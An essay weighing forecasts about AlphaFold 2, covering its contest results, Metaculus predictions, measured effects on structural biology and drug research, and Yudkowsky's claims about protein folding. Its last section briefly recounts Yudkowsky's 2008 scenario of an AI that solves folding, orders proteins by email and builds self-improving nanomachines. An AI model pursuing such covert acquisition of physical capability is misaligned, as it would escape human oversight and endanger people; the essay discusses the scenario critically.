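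He had forecast that the typical error in atomic positions would be 4 ångströms by 2022. AlphaFold 2 got to 1.6 in 2020, while the next-best group was about where he had expected the field to be. He compared this to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which deep learning first beat older methods in 2012, and wrote that AlphaFold 2 was like having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012. That would be a jump of eight years, and his forecast for scores above 90 was wrong by a similar amount. His surprise doesn't by itself show a departure from the trend line, because he had allowed for progress to slow down near the top. But he knew the field as well as almost anyone and was working on the problem himself.

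A commenter on the 2021 exchange tested Yudkowsky's "flatfooted" charge against forecasts on Metaculus. Since early 2019, forecasters there had put the chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031 at more than 80 per cent. The commenter concluded that the breakthrough itself had not surprised them much, though its early date probably had.

A rough calculation shows how early. There were six contests due between 2020 and 2030. Suppose each had the same chance, p, of producing the breakthrough if none had come before. An 80 per cent chance overall leaves a 20 per cent chance that all six fail:

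(1 − p)⁶ = 0.2, so p ≈ 0.24

On that assumption, the forecasters gave CASP14 about one chance in four. Events with those odds happen often, so AlphaFold 2 was no great surprise to anyone who gave it that chance. But the equal split is generous to 2020, since someone who shared AlQuraishi's expectations would have put most of the probability on later contests. On the other hand, the question had strict criteria, which AlphaFold 2 did not technically meet. Forecasters who thought a result meeting those criteria was likely by 2031 must have thought one as good as AlphaFold 2 was at least as likely.

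Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) opened in December 2021 and drew 127 forecasters, who gave Alphabet a 90 per cent chance of winning at the next contest, CASP15, in 2022. DeepMind did not enter, and the question resolved No.

The Metaculus essay predicted this better than the crowd did. It expected any Alphabet entry to win, but gave only even odds that Alphabet would enter. One reason was that DeepMind had already gained publicity from CASP. Another was that designing proteins or finding drugs might be a better demonstration for Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company Alphabet had just set up. Allowing also for the chance that another group would win, the essay put Alphabet's chance of winning at 40 per cent.

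## Did it change biology as predicted?

Many scientists expected AlphaFold 2 to speed up both basic biology and drug discovery. DeepMind presented structure prediction as a complement to slow and expensive experiments. The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, quote the CASP14 assessor Andrei Lupas as saying that AlphaFold 2 would change medicine, research and bioengineering, and then "everything". Carlos Outeiral, a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020) that fast and accurate predictions "could massively improve the productivity of drug discovery", though he warned that structure was only one factor. A commenter in adamShimi's LessWrong thread linked to his post.

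John Wentworth made the opposite forecast in the same thread. He predicted that AlphaFold 2 "won't make much difference" to biology or medicine. The one big effect he expected was that funding agencies would stop spending so much on protein structures, a field he called "95% useless". When adamShimi asked why, Wentworth said biologists mainly want to know which reactions a protein takes part in and how fast they go. For a simple reaction between two molecules, A and B, the speed is

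rate = k × (concentration of A) × (concentration of B)

where k is a number called the rate constant. Someone who has measured k can work out how fast the reaction runs without knowing the shape of either molecule. To get k from the shape takes a further simulation, which Wentworth thought was about as expensive as predicting the fold, and slower and less precise than measuring k directly. He admitted that measurements cannot tell anyone how a change to the protein would change k, but he didn't think simulations could do that faster than a new experiment either.

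A user called chemslug replied that shape matters a great deal for interfering with a protein. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to proteins, and a structure shows how the molecule fits and how a chemist might make it bind more tightly. But chemslug was inclined to think this binding would be hard to simulate with AlphaFold. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that many rough simulations could at least shorten the list of things a protein might bind to. Spiracular answered that there were too many combinations, and that a protein's shape doesn't reveal whether it ever meets its supposed partner inside a cell. Kosoy still expected deep learning to predict binding between proteins eventually, because the physics is mostly the same as within a single protein chain.

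In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky said AlphaFold 2 had not had much impact on the real world because people could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining delay was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". He also said AlphaFold 2 supported his view, on record since 2008, that a superintelligence could solve protein folding.

### What scientists did with the predictions

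DeepMind released the code and the first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and had released more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein found no slowdown in the number of structures that laboratories determined by experiment, although Wentworth's view of funding implied there would be one. They counted 61,638 structures, after removing duplicates, that were deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. More than 60 per cent of the last deposits used data collected after the release, so the laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Steady output does not prove that funding was steady, but it makes a large cut unlikely.

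The predictions also made some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers can use a similar known structure as a starting point for working out the positions of the atoms. Before the release, they used this shortcut for just under half of the proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By the end of the period, researchers who used it on proteins without a close relative in the archive started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

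Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 to find out whether other biologists changed what they studied. About 8 per cent of the proteins in the database they used already had a measured structure when the predictions came out. AlphaFold added little for these, so they formed the comparison group. Research on the other proteins, excluding papers that reported structures, rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the comparison group, and by 35 to 40 per cent in 2024 alone. Research on the two groups had followed similar trends before the release.

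This is good evidence that attention shifted, but a relative figure cannot show whether biologists did more research in total or moved from one group of proteins to the other. AlphaFold may not fully explain the shift. Only about 2 per cent of protein papers in 2024 cited any of its three main papers, far too few to account for the rise by themselves. But many people probably use the free database without citing it, and papers on the newly predicted proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers on the comparison group.

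Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar shift among the experimenters. They analysed 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited a closely related protein more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

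The comparison with the old trend is weak, because a share can't keep falling in a straight line forever. But the change was concentrated in proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted with confidence, and papers that did not cite AlphaFold did not show it, so a coincidence seems unlikely. Sun and colleagues also compared 248,191 later papers that used structures with a proper comparison group, papers that mentioned genes but did not use structures. Relative to that group, the share of structure-using papers on genes with no measured structure was 5.2 percentage points higher by 2025.

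*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, compares researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists and with researchers who built on other prominent recent methods. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than the other structural biologists, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. The report does not claim to establish cause and effect, and productive laboratories may simply adopt new tools sooner.

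A rise of 45 per cent can be consistent with the flat total that Hill and Stein found. According to Sun and colleagues, papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024. Even if all the laboratories behind those papers produced 45 per cent more structures than they would have otherwise, the total would rise by only about 7 per cent, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

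Some of this work has led to discoveries. Hill and Stein describe one from the laboratory of the biochemist Andrea Pauli. Her team had shown that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for another protein, Tmem81, helped them propose that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea. This is close to what Kosoy had hoped for, since the structure helped the researchers work out what Bouncer binds to.

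In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The biochemist David Baker received the other half for protein design. The prize came four years after CASP14, which is unusually quick for a Nobel. This shows that other scientists valued the method highly, but not that patients had benefited from it.

### Has it produced medicines?

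Hill and Stein repeated their comparison for early drug research, using a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. They found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished, so the study could have missed an increase inside the industry.

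One possible explanation is that biologists had already measured the structures of most proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt this, because a US National Institutes of Health programme estimates that drugs could act on up to 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them. They think it more likely that chemists need to know what a protein does, and how it contributes to a disease, before they look for a drug. Research linking the newly predicted proteins to disease has increased, so drug research may follow.

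Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a more encouraging result. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article. But they found no significant effect for researchers or laboratories, and a clinical article may cite a paper only as background. By March 2025 they had counted 267 clinical articles directly linked to AlphaFold 2, compared with nearly 41,000 papers overall.

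Drug development normally takes 10 to 15 years. The HIV drug saquinavir took six, from the first structure of its target in 1989 to approval in 1995, because regulators sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. A project that started from a prediction released in July 2021 would win approval in 2027 at that speed, or between 2031 and 2036 at the normal speed. In April 2026, Hill and Stein still thought it too early to expect new drugs from AlphaFold on the market, or even in clinical trials.

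The case of saquinavir supports Yudkowsky's argument about bureaucracy, since faster reviews saved years. But his own example, a vaccine, is unusually easy, because researchers know which virus they want to stop and often which of its proteins to use. For many diseases, nobody knows the right target. The binding experiments that Hill and Stein counted also happen long before a company asks a regulator for permission to test a drug on people, so slow approval cannot directly explain why their number did not increase.

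Trials also produce information that better design would not. Outeiral gives an example in his 2026 essay, *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. Chemists working on doramapimod, a drug for inflammatory disease, found that adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) changed a molecule's potency 250-fold. A good chemist can explain the difference from the structure, but the drug failed in phase III, the last stage of trials before approval.

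### Complexes, drug binding and protein design

Kosoy's prediction about proteins binding to other proteins proved right fairly quickly. CASP (2024) reports a large increase in the accuracy of predicted complexes at the 2022 contest, mainly from AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it, though accuracy was still lower than for single proteins. Kosoy had appealed to shared physics, whereas Outeiral's explanation is that two proteins that must bind to each other tend to mutate in correlated ways, so sequence alignments contain clues about complexes too.

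A drug has no evolutionary history and so leaves no such clues. At the 2022 contest, deep learning could not yet match older methods at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, as chemslug had feared. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs addressed this problem with AlphaFold 3 in 2024. The model was an advance, but Outeiral describes a test that casts doubt on how much physics it has learned. Researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with the smallest one, glycine, which removed the parts that normally hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed ATP in exactly the same position. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead, the models still placed ATP inside it.

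Results like this are part of Outeiral's case that progress has slowed. Isomorphic Labs has raised $600 million and then $2 billion more, far more than AlphaFold 2 cost, and its latest system, IsoDDE, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. Outeiral considers that an incremental gain and thinks the field has nearly exhausted what it can learn from evolution. He also expects secrecy to slow the field. In 2020 he worried that DeepMind would keep AlphaFold 2's code private. DeepMind published that code, but AlphaFold 3 first appeared without any, and Isomorphic Labs has revealed little about how IsoDDE works.

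His opinion of AlphaFold 2 has hardly changed. In 2020 he thought it might be among the most important scientific achievements of the century, and in 2026 he called it the greatest scientific advance he had witnessed. The disappointment is with what came next. Almost any successor would look incremental next to AlphaFold 2, but doubling the accuracy on hard cases is a substantial improvement by ordinary standards.

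The slowdown is also hard to see in protein design, where one of Outeiral's doubts from 2020 proved wrong. He had questioned whether AlphaFold 2 would work on designed proteins, which have no natural relatives to align, or on antibodies, whose alignments are not very informative. AlphaFold 2 became a standard design tool anyway. Other programs propose a shape and a sequence to fit it, and AlphaFold predicts how that sequence will fold, so designers can discard many failures before making any proteins. According to Outeiral, success rates rose about tenfold within months. He suggests that this works because designers choose simple, stable shapes, which AlphaFold can find with little searching.

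AI design later extended to antibodies. According to Outeiral, a first attempt in 2023 failed. About two years later, four companies independently reported designing antibodies from scratch, with success rates from just under 10 per cent to slightly above it. Designing a protein to bind a given small molecule also seems to be easier than predicting how a given molecule will bind to an existing protein. Wentworth's argument was compatible with these results because it concerned measuring the reactions of existing proteins, and a new protein can't be measured until it has been designed.

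### Did it vindicate Yudkowsky on protein folding?

Yudkowsky's claim goes back to a scenario in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which an AI solves protein folding, orders custom-made proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build microscopic machines that build better ones. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humans in the AI's role. They live in a simulation run by slower and less intelligent beings, and solve those beings' equivalent of protein folding in about a century, or roughly a twentieth of a second in the beings' time.

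Yudkowsky used AlphaFold 2 to answer his critics. In a comment under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he recalled that some people had doubted the protein folding problem was solvable, and pointed out that a system "far below the level of superintelligence" had now solved it. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he wrote that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve it without "planet-sized supercomputers", and that this objection had become less common after AlphaFold 2.

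Another commenter objected in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had not fully solved the problem. It relies on sequence alignments, so the commenter thought it would be inadequate for inventing proteins from scratch. Yudkowsky agreed that the full problem remained open. Nobody could give AlphaFold 2 a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it in a realistic wet environment, and he said this was why general nanotechnology based on proteins did not yet exist.

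That concession is significant because the 2008 scenario depended on the part he agreed was still unsolved. The scenario defined cracking the problem as being able to make proteins that "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction", not just to predict their shapes.

For the shapes of natural proteins, AlphaFold 2 defeats the argument about supercomputers, since DeepMind trained it with modest computing power. But it learned from a large archive of measured structures and the evolutionary record of many more proteins. The humans in *That Alien Message* work out most of what they know from very little data, and AlphaFold 2 is no evidence that this is possible. The objector was too pessimistic about design, though. People can now choose a target and design a protein that binds to it, which is a simple kind of function and a step towards what Yudkowsky had in mind.

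### How the four predictions stand

The scientists who expected AlphaFold 2 to speed up biology were partly right. It made some experiments easier and very probably drew researchers towards neglected proteins, but there is much less evidence that biology as a whole sped up. It is too early to judge their hopes for medicine. The first useful sign would be more binding experiments on the newly predicted proteins, which could appear years before any approved drug.

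Wentworth underestimated the effect on biology, and the decline he expected in structural work has not happened. His prediction about medicine has been right so far, but it is too early to judge because the first drugs have not had time to get through trials.

Yudkowsky's claim about bureaucracy does not fit the delay so far, most of which comes before regulators have anything to decide. It will get a fairer test if AlphaFold produces many promising drugs that then wait years for approval. He was right that a machine could predict the shapes of natural proteins without enormous computing power. It is still an open question whether a superintelligence could design the working molecular machinery in his scenario.
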